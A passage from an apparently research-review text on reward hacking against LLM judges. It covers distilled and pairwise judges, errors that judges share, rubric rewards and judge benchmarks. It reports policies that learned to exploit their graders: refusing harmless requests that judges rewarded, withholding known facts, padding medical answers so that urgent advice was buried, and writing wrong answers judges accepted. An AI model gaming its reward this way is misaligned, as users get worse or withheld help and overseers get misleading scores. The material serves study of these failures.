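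The pairwise judge also had 8 billion parameters. It compared each answer with the seven others in its group, and the reward was the share of comparisons the answer won. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge. A policy trained against a non-reasoning pairwise judge ended up severely hacking its reward, while the scores the reference judge gave the policy trained against the reasoning version rose, as in the pointwise experiments.

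An off-the-shelf Qwen3 4B, which reasoned but had received no judge training, produced only a limited improvement. Reasoning by itself was therefore not enough.

### Equal agreement, different policies

The judges' agreement scores come from separate experiments, but putting them side by side shows how little they predicted.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policies under the reference judge |
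|---|---|---|
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | Rose |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.34 | Rose |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium length | 85.99 | Improved, but less |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, short | 79.88 | Hacked the judge more severely |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Hacked the judge |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Hacked the judge |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Hacked the judge |
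| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Hacked the judge |

The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.94 for agreement and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 85.99, a meaningless difference on 738 answers. But policies trained against the distilled judge kept scoring higher with the reference judge, while the scores of those trained against the other judge fell. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but it also failed.

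The first comparison involves judges of different sizes, but the larger judge failed, so size can't explain the result. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges started from the same model and differed by only 0.84 points, yet the policies trained against them also ended differently. This resembles Lai and colleagues' experiment with two judges of almost equal accuracy, except that here the main difference is the training method. Liu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so they do not show how much the outcome varies by chance.

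### Two explanations

One explanation is that reasoning improves the judge. Liu and colleagues suggest that supervising the reasoning process, not only the final grade, may be critical. A judge that has learned how to evaluate answers could keep grading sensibly when the policy starts to write answers unlike those the judge was trained on.

The other explanation is that distillation gives the training judge the same flaws as the reference judge, so the policy still hacks the training judge but the reference judge cannot detect it.

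The two explanations can both be partly right. Suppose the scores are

training judge = q + s + u
reference judge = q + s

where q is true quality, s is the error that both judges share and u is the training judge's own error. A test of agreement between the judges can detect only u. If q, s and u are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, selecting answers with high training scores increases true quality by a third of the apparent gain. The reference judge reports two-thirds.

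If distillation removes u entirely, the real gain rises to half of the apparent gain. The judge has improved, but the whole apparent gain still looks real when measured by the reference judge. After long training, the result can be much worse, because the policy can find kinds of answer with a very high s and a low q, such as a refusal that both judges reward.

The explanations make different predictions when something other than the reference judge measures quality:

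| Test | If reasoning makes a better judge | If distillation passes on shared flaws |
|---|---|---|
| People grade the answers without knowing their source | Policies from distilled judges do best | Their advantage disappears or reverses |
| A judge reasons as well but learned from another teacher | gpt-oss-120b still grades its policies highly | gpt-oss-120b detects more of the hacking |
| Judges learn to reason by reinforcement learning alone | Their policies also rise | Their policies exploit flaws that gpt-oss-120b detects |

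Liu and colleagues have already done the last of these tests. The result favours shared flaws, but it doesn't rule out that distilled reasoning is simply better than the reasoning a small judge develops by itself. The refusals are stronger evidence, because few people would give full marks to an assistant that refused to write a harmless essay. At least the late rise of the Llama policy, then, can't have been a real improvement. Its earlier, slower rise may have been one, but Liu and colleagues did not have people grade the answers.

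GPT-4.1's scores complicate the distillation explanation, because the same policy fooled GPT-4.1 even though none of the judges had been distilled from it. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may have similar weaknesses because both come from OpenAI, or the flaw may be common among language models. If it is common, the Qwen3 judges could have had it before distillation.

### How widely judges share errors

Zhou (2026) provides evidence in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that some flaws extend across model families. A Qwen3 4B model solved primary-school arithmetic problems in a format that kept it from reasoning at length. It then judged its own answers without a reference answer and trained on those verdicts with DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20 per cent.

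Zhou then gave the answers to other judges. These are the percentages of wrong answers each one accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Any of these judges would have been a poor reference judge, because the policy's wrong answers became more convincing to all of them. Requiring a unanimous verdict from three families helped less than one might expect, partly because the judges tended to make the same errors. Before training, the three judges unanimously accepted 44 per cent of wrong answers, compared with the 24 per cent they would have accepted if their errors had been independent. After training, even judges with independent errors would have unanimously accepted 47 per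 cent, because each judge accepted so many wrong answers by itself.

A judge told to recompute the result while looking at the policy's answer still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 per cent. Reasoning can therefore make a judge much harder to fool, at least on arithmetic problems it can solve, but the judge must reason independently of the answer under review.

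Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers, which trains the policy to withhold them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama policy answered correctly. A strict Qwen3.5 9B judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy declined to name 98 per cent of the other such capitals that it had named correctly before.

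The policy still knew most of the capitals it had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94 per cent of those questions correctly. They confirmed the cause by changing only the 12 verdicts. With a more lenient set of rejections copied from the same judge, the refusal rate was 5 per cent when all 12 answers were accepted and 90 per cent when all were rejected.

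Judges from four laboratories shared the doubt. Even when trained against a majority vote of five judges, the two policies refused to answer questions about 85 and 95 per cent of the capitals they had known. Overall accuracy and the total number of refusals looked normal because the policies refused less often on other subjects. If one of these judges had been used as a reference to check another, it would have approved many of the refusals. Training with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge caused no such loss, so a reference judge can expose a shared error if it has knowledge the training judge lacks.

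A panel's size can therefore give a false impression of its independence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis by Kohli of nine leading judges from seven model families, which together provided only about two effective independent votes. The standard formula behind such estimates is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between them. For nine judges to count as two, ρ must be about 0.44. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends testing a panel on whether exploits transfer between its members and on the quality of the finished task, since agreement within the panel reveals neither.

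### The nearest replication

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a similar comparison with what looks like the opposite result. The reference judge was a Qwen3 32B model that had learned to predict Reddit votes on short stories and gave its verdicts without reasoning. It labelled pairs of stories for Qwen3 training judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned by imitating the verdicts, and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on whether their verdicts were right.

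The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But in online DPO, where the judge picks the better of two newly written stories, policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak Elo in seven of eight comparisons. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, enough to win about two-thirds of head-to-head matchups. The confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons.

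One run with a reasoning judge shows the usual pattern of reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are not comparable. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues take this kind of gap between judging and training as evidence that more reasoning does not necessarily make a judge more robust.

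The results of the two studies can be reconciled. The reference judge in the story experiment wrote no reasoning for the training judges to imitate, so the reasoning judges in that experiment resemble the ones Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed. In both studies, the most successful judges had learned by imitating everything the reference judge wrote, which included reasoning in the case of gpt-oss-120b but was only a verdict in the case of the story judge. Similarity to the reference judge therefore fits both sets of results better than reasoning does.

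Raychev and colleagues also suggest that when a policy's stories move far from the training data, fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from. A non-reasoning reference judge and non-reasoning training judges from the same family might then share those preferences. Raychev and colleagues did not test this, but they propose comparing the reference judge with the original Qwen3 32B on human stories and on stories from early and late in policy training.

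Another model, Qwen3 235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies' best checkpoints. It picked the story from the policies trained against non-reasoning judges 42 times, which is close to chance.

| Training judges | Wins implied by the reference judge's ratings | Wins according to Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 69% | 17 of 40 (43%) |
| 14B | 82% | 25 of 40 (63%) |

In both settings, the implied figure lies above the 95 per cent interval for the second judge's verdicts. This suggests that some of the measured advantage was specific to the reference judge. Some of it may also come from choosing each policy's best checkpoint by the reference judge's ratings, which favours checkpoints it happened to overrate. The second judge used different criteria, and it was not a fully independent check because it belonged to the same model family.

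The stories also became less varied, which their high ratings did not reflect. When the judges had 4 billion parameters, the best checkpoint of the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge opened 94 per cent of its stories with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot detect this, however well it reasons.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train judges on the same grades but vary their reasoning. Four judges could start from Qwen3 8B and learn gpt-oss-120b's grades. The first would grade without reasoning first, the second would learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and the third would imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The fourth would imitate reasoning of similar length from another laboratory's model, filtered to keep only reasoning that led to gpt-oss-120b's grade.

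The same Llama policy would then be trained several times against each judge. Both teachers and a group of people would grade the answers at regular intervals, without knowing which policy wrote them. Some prompts should have a hidden answer key, as in Zhou's experiment, so that part of the result doesn't depend on subjective grading.

If people prefer the policies from both distilled judges to the other two, then distilled reasoning makes a better judge, whichever model supplied it. If each of those policies scores well only with the teacher of the judge it was trained against, distillation has passed on the teacher's flaws. If the policies score well with both teachers but not with people, that would suggest a flaw common to language models. Grading at intervals matters because a policy could improve for several hundred steps before it starts exploiting its judge.

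This would take a lot of compute. With a reasoning judge, a 1,200-step run took Liu and colleagues about 120 hours on 64 A100 processors, or nearly 7,700 processor-hours. A first step that needs much less compute would be to have all their existing judges, and the untrained Qwen3 models, grade the refusals that the Llama policy has already written. If only the distilled judges accept the refusals, they probably acquired the flaw from gpt-oss-120b. If the other judges accept them too, the flaw was there before distillation, and the policies trained against those judges had found an easier exploit first.

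## Rubric judges and what rubrics leave out

Rubrics improved a judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments but did not stop policies from hacking it. In the CHERRL experiments, policies learned biases that researchers had planted in a rubric reward. Training can also go wrong when the judge is accurate and no bias has been planted, because a rubric may leave out something that matters.

### How criteria become a reward

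Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. One version of their reward is a weighted average of the verdicts:

reward = Σ w(k) · g(k) / Σ w(k)

Here w(k) is the weight of criterion k, and g(k) is 1 if the verifier judges that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In some other rubrics, faults have a negative weight.

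Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has three criteria (the weights are illustrative):

| Criterion | Weight | The policy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care | 5 | Meets it |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 3 | Lists only two |
| Recommends no unsafe medicine | 2 | Meets it |

The correct reward is (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the verifier accepts two warning signs as three, the reward rises to 1.0, an error that a better verifier would catch. But suppose the policy lists three signs and puts the advice about urgent care after two pages of general information. The answer then meets every criterion and earns 1.0 even from a perfect verifier, although a worried parent may never reach that advice.

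Gunjal and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 7B policy scored 35.9 per cent on HealthBench when its judge had a rubric for each prompt, and 23.9 per cent when the judge simply graded answers from 1 to 10. The judge in the better run read the whole rubric and gave a single grade instead of using the formula. HealthBench also scores answers with physician-written rubrics, so a gain there is weak evidence about qualities that rubrics tend to omit.

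### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI measured verifier errors separately from rubric omissions. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The verifier was either GPT-4o mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, or gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their reference judge. Their own reference was a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between its reward and the verifier's must come from different verdicts on individual criteria.

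With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the training reward rose steeply in both domains while the panel's reward levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, and was 0.36 at step 450. Training with this weak verifier therefore produced some real improvement, by the rubric's standards, before the gains stopped. With gpt-oss-120b, the two rewards rose together.

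To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They looked only at newly credited criteria, those the verifier marked as met at the later checkpoint but not the earlier one.

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 per cent. This estimate is cautious because it counts only unanimous rejections.

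| Training verifier | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o mini as the verifier in medicine, the larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave them higher rewards than it gave the 7-billion-parameter policy.

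The rate can rise without any increase in exploitation. Suppose the policy gains 100 genuine credits and 64 false ones between two checkpoints, so 39 per cent of its new credits are false. If it later gains only 34 genuine credits and another 64 false ones, the rate is 65 per cent. Genuine progress did slow in these runs, which probably explains part of the rise. But the training reward kept climbing after the panel's reward had levelled off, which means that false credits were accumulating rather than just replacing one another.

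As an outside check, GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained against GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each domain. The panel members' F1 scores, averaged over criteria met and not met, were between 79 and 82. gpt-oss-120b scored 80 in both domains, and GPT-4o mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak verifier scored only four to six points below the strong one on fixed answers, but its exploitation rate was far higher. The experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models under different rubrics,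 so this comparison doesn't test the panel on answers from a policy trained against a verifier.

### Three kinds of verifier error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The answers in the table are illustrative.

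| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that the verifier wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Lists at least three symptoms | Lists two symptoms |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says that the baby needs urgent care | Says that fevers in young babies can be serious |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | States that blood volume rises in pregnancy |

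GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the errors come from rubric checking in general and not from one model's weaknesses. However, the same two models described and sorted every case, which may have made the errors look more alike than they were.

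These errors are harder to screen out than an empty answer. A filter can reject an answer that is only a bracket, but an answer that gives two of three symptoms is relevant and mostly right, and only a careful reading shows that it is incomplete.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Consulting three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs only the policy. They call it the self-internalisation gap, and compute it in three steps:

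1. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions.
2. The researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without.
3. They subtract the first figure from the second:

gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)] per token

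The gap is normally negative because the policy saw the rubric when it wrote the answers. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

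Within each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop the runs with GPT-4o mini early.

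The practical benefit was modest. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the smallest gap had a panel reward at most 0.13 per cent lower than the best checkpoint's. For the checkpoint with the highest training reward, it was between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent lower. A developer needs the policy's probabilities to use this method, and these are available during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked whether the gap was closing because the answers the policy wrote with the rubric visible were getting worse. In medicine, the panel's reward for those answers instead rose from 0.75 before training to 0.82 at step 450. The untrained model with a rubric scored about twice as high as the trained policy ever did without one. It could already write most of what the rubrics required, so a large part of what it had to learn was which points a rubric was likely to contain.

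Answer length doesn't explain the changes in the gap either. Answers grew most in the runs with GPT-4o mini, to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, and those were the runs in which the gap stopped closing.

The gap uses the answer written with the rubric as the ideal, so if the rubric omits something important, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse. This appears to have happened in the medical run with gpt-oss-120b.

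### The same judges with and without the rubric

The panel compared that run's final policy with the untrained model on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubrics and once without them. It graded each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table counts the prompts on which a majority of the panel chose a winner both times.

| | Without the rubric, prefers the untrained model | Without the rubric, prefers the trained policy |
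|---|---|---|
| With the rubric, prefers the untrained model | 51 | 8 |
| With the rubric, prefers the trained policy | 304 | 69 |

With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 of the 432 prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 355. The average grades without a rubric suggest why:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
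| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger verifier reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall grade fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. But even in science, the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons without a rubric. The disagreement was milder on HealthBench, where the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 407 of 718 prompts.

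### Missing criteria, or the way they add up

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the content of the rubrics. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, while 8.6 per cent rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

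Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met, so the additional mistakes went with making more claims rather than with a higher error rate. The researchers did not change the rubrics in any run to test whether the damage would disappear.

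*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) did change them, and reproduced the reversal in medicine with a Qwen3 4B policy. The policy's HealthBench score on criteria specific to each prompt rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on other criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

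The paper attributes the fall to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing the main point by covering easier ones. Edits to the untrained model's answers showed how strong this incentive was. On a 100-point scale, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the roughly one-point change from rewording an answer.

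The paper then trained policies on altered versions of the reward. These are their scores on the physicians' criteria:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if the answer meets all of its criteria | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, but one overall grade | 36.7 |
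| Weighted sum plus one criterion on answering the question and staying in scope | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups plus the same added criterion | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so how they are combined does matter. Adding one missing criterion to the ordinary weighted sum recovered almost as much, which also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Some gain was to be expected, because the added criterion covers nearly what the physicians' criteria test. Even with both changes, the policy stayed 11 points below the untrained model.

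The shorter limit hardly helped, and the paper concludes that length is not the cause. But the test does not rule length out, because answers under that limit still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000.

Human-written rubrics may have a similar weakness. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), training on them improved every benchmark score except a win rate that corrects for answer length. Adding new criteria during training brought further gains. Two later methods also target the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies which criteria count at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts.

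### Whether to trust judges without a rubric

If the judges' verdicts are unreliable, the comparison without rubrics does not show that training made the answers worse. Even without rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to grade conciseness and to base the grade for factual correctness on the number of false claims, with the lowest grade for five or more. An answer almost three times as long, with the same error rate, would therefore get a lower grade for correctness. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the shorter answer.

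The best-known bias of LLM judges, a preference for longer answers, would have favoured the trained policy. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models ranked one another's answers to clinicians' questions on five general criteria, none of which was conciseness. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74 per cent of decided pairs.

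Judges differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared answers with padded versions of the same content. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the longer version by 40 percentage points, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter version by 12 points.

Ansari and colleagues also found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, and that removing the criteria did not reduce the effect. This self-preference can't easily explain the panel's reversal, because both sets of answers came from versions of Qwen2.5.

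A more serious difficulty is that judges without a rubric can contradict one another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare trained and untrained policies in four domains. These are the percentages of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
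| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In science, the two judges disagreed about whether the trained policy's answers were better. Those answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra material worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The claim that rubric training made science answers worse therefore depends on which judge is used. The evidence is stronger in medicine, where both of these judges and all three panel members preferred the untrained model.

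Evidence from human experts gives some support to overall comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess model-written work on 30 legal tasks, produced at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' direct comparisons matched the intended order far better than their rubric scores did, with average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15 respectively. LLM graders showed the same pattern.

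Gunjal and colleagues found the opposite in medicine, where judges of every size were better at telling a good answer from a deliberately altered copy when they had a rubric. A rubric may help a judge find a specific flaw, while a direct comparison may work better when answers differ in many ways, as they do after policy training.

Neither *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* nor Mahmoud and colleagues had clinicians compare the trained and untrained answers directly. A good first comparison would use the 304 medical prompts on which the panel reversed its verdict.

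## Benchmarks that test judges outside their training distribution

Developers usually choose a judge by its benchmark scores. A judge benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers with known verdicts, and it is most informative when it differs from the judge's training data. Some benchmarks change the questions or the difficulty of the comparison. Others change the answers' style or wording, or plant a known bias in them.

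### RewardBench and its overlap with training data

The older common baseline is *RewardBench* (2024), which uses pairs of responses covering chat, reasoning and safety. The score is essentially the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better response, so guessing gives 50 per cent. By the end of 2024 the best reward models scored 95 per cent or more, which left little room to tell them apart.

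Part of that success came from training on prompts that overlapped with RewardBench's. Many judges learn from the Skywork preference data, whose developers later removed nearly 5,000 of its 80,000 pairs because of this overlap.

Resemblance seems to matter more than copied prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained scalar reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 SFT, on different preference data. With the same training settings, accuracy was as follows:

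| Test | Tulu 3 data | Skywork data |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 63.5 | 61.0 |

Most of the Skywork model's lead remains on RewardBench 2, which has new prompts, so memorised prompts can't explain most of the lead. The lead disappears when the test is predicting human votes. Training on Skywork data apparently prepares a judge more for RewardBench-style tests than for predicting what people prefer. Other runs on the same data gave similar figures.

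### New questions and a new domain

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them real user queries that had never been public. In five of its six categories, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so a random choice is right 25 per cent of the time. One prompt is a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The good answer is that it is acute and scalene, and the bad ones are that it is obtuse.

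The sixth category, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The judge must score every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones:

lowest right − highest wrong > highest right − lowest right

A judge that scores "red" 2.0, "green" 1.7 and "brown" 0.9 passes, because the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.8) is larger than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.3). A judge that scored "red" far above "green" would train a policy to answer "red" every time.

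In the 2025 results, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 led with 84.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 on 76.5. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 66.3 on the hardest category, which tests exact instructions such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

Most of the new prompts come from WildChat, which also supplied the training prompts for *Self-Taught Evaluators* and much of J1's data, so they are not outside every judge's training distribution. In the Focus category, the bad answers respond to slightly altered versions of the prompt, and both projects made training pairs the same way. A judge that checks only whether an answer is on topic would do well in this category, and several scalar models score above 96 per cent.

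*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) moves further from general chat by testing judges on Chinese law. About 30 models answered tasks that ranged from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Rules or a language model scored the answers against the task's requirements, and human annotators then checked each proposed pair of answers. The benchmark keeps the 1,331 pairs for which the annotators agreed with the scoring. In a sentence-prediction item, for example, the judge compares two analyses of a case that each end in a proposed sentence. Accuracy is averaged over both orders of presentation, and chance is 50 per cent.

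| Judge | RewardBench 2 | LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 78.5 |

The judge that scores highest on RewardBench 2 scores lowest of these four on legal answers. The Qwen-based model from the same family does much better, perhaps because Qwen models are better at Chinese. The benchmark therefore does not separate the effect of a new domain from that of a new language. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 68.2, slightly above the 65.8 of the Qwen2.5 model it started from.

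Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 86.9. In a blind recheck of 5 per cent of the pairs, human annotators agreed on about 84 per cent, excluding ties, so small differences between the top judges may reflect noise in the labels. Adding a reference answer to the prompt raised Claude's score to 91.8 and Qwen3 14B's from 77.8 to 86.1.

### Correctness with and without a reference answer

JudgeBench gives judges harder comparisons. Its 350 pairs come from difficult datasets in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and each pair has one right and one wrong answer. A typical pair might be two GPT-4o solutions to the same physics question, only one of which reaches the right option. Because both are written in the same manner, style gives the judge little help in telling them apart.

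In *JudgeBench* (2024), LLM judges see each pair in both orders, so a judge that guessed independently each time would score 25 per cent on average, and one with a consistent but uninformed preference would score 50 per cent. Reward models score each answer separately, so their chance level is 50 per cent. The survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in the original results GPT-4o was often only slightly better than chance, and reward models scored between 59 and 64 per cent.

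More recent small judges still score low on it. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.4 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 37.1 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, presumably counting only verdicts that held with the responses in either order. Ordinary judge training raised the Qwen2.5 model's score to 53.4 per cent.

VerifyBench tests verifiers on items that each contain a question, a reference answer and one model-written answer, such as 215 minutes where the reference is 205. The measure is accuracy, and guessing gives 50 per cent on a balanced set.

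In 2025, Master-RM scored 84.4 per cent on the hard version of VerifyBench, only about two points above Multi-sub RM, which accepted empty answers far more often. VerifyBench barely tests how judges handle empty answers, because its items are genuine attempts at the question.

### Changes of style and wording

RM-Bench tests whether judges favour correct answers over wrong ones when the style varies. Each prompt has a correct answer and one with a subtle error, both written in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A hard item might pair a bare, correct "205 minutes" with a carefully formatted explanation that wrongly reaches 215. The score is accuracy over the combinations, and chance on a single comparison is 50 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' 2026 tests, Qwen3 8B scored 61.7 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.8 per cent.

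*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewords RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not alter which answer is better. In one original item, the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", the preferred answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected answer lists three animals. The paraphrased version changes the request to two species that inhabit the sea and rewords both answers. The benchmark measures how much a judge's accuracy falls from the original items to the altered ones, so a perfectly robust judge scores zero.

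One transformation exploits a flaw in RewardBench. In its mathematics pairs, the result always appears in a LaTeX box in the correct answer and under an "Answer" heading in the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar reward model, fell from 95 to 73 per cent.

Suppose this model chooses by format alone on a share f of the pairs, and is right on a share a of the others regardless of format. Then

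f + (1 − f)a = 0.95 before the swap

(1 − f)a = 0.73 after the swap

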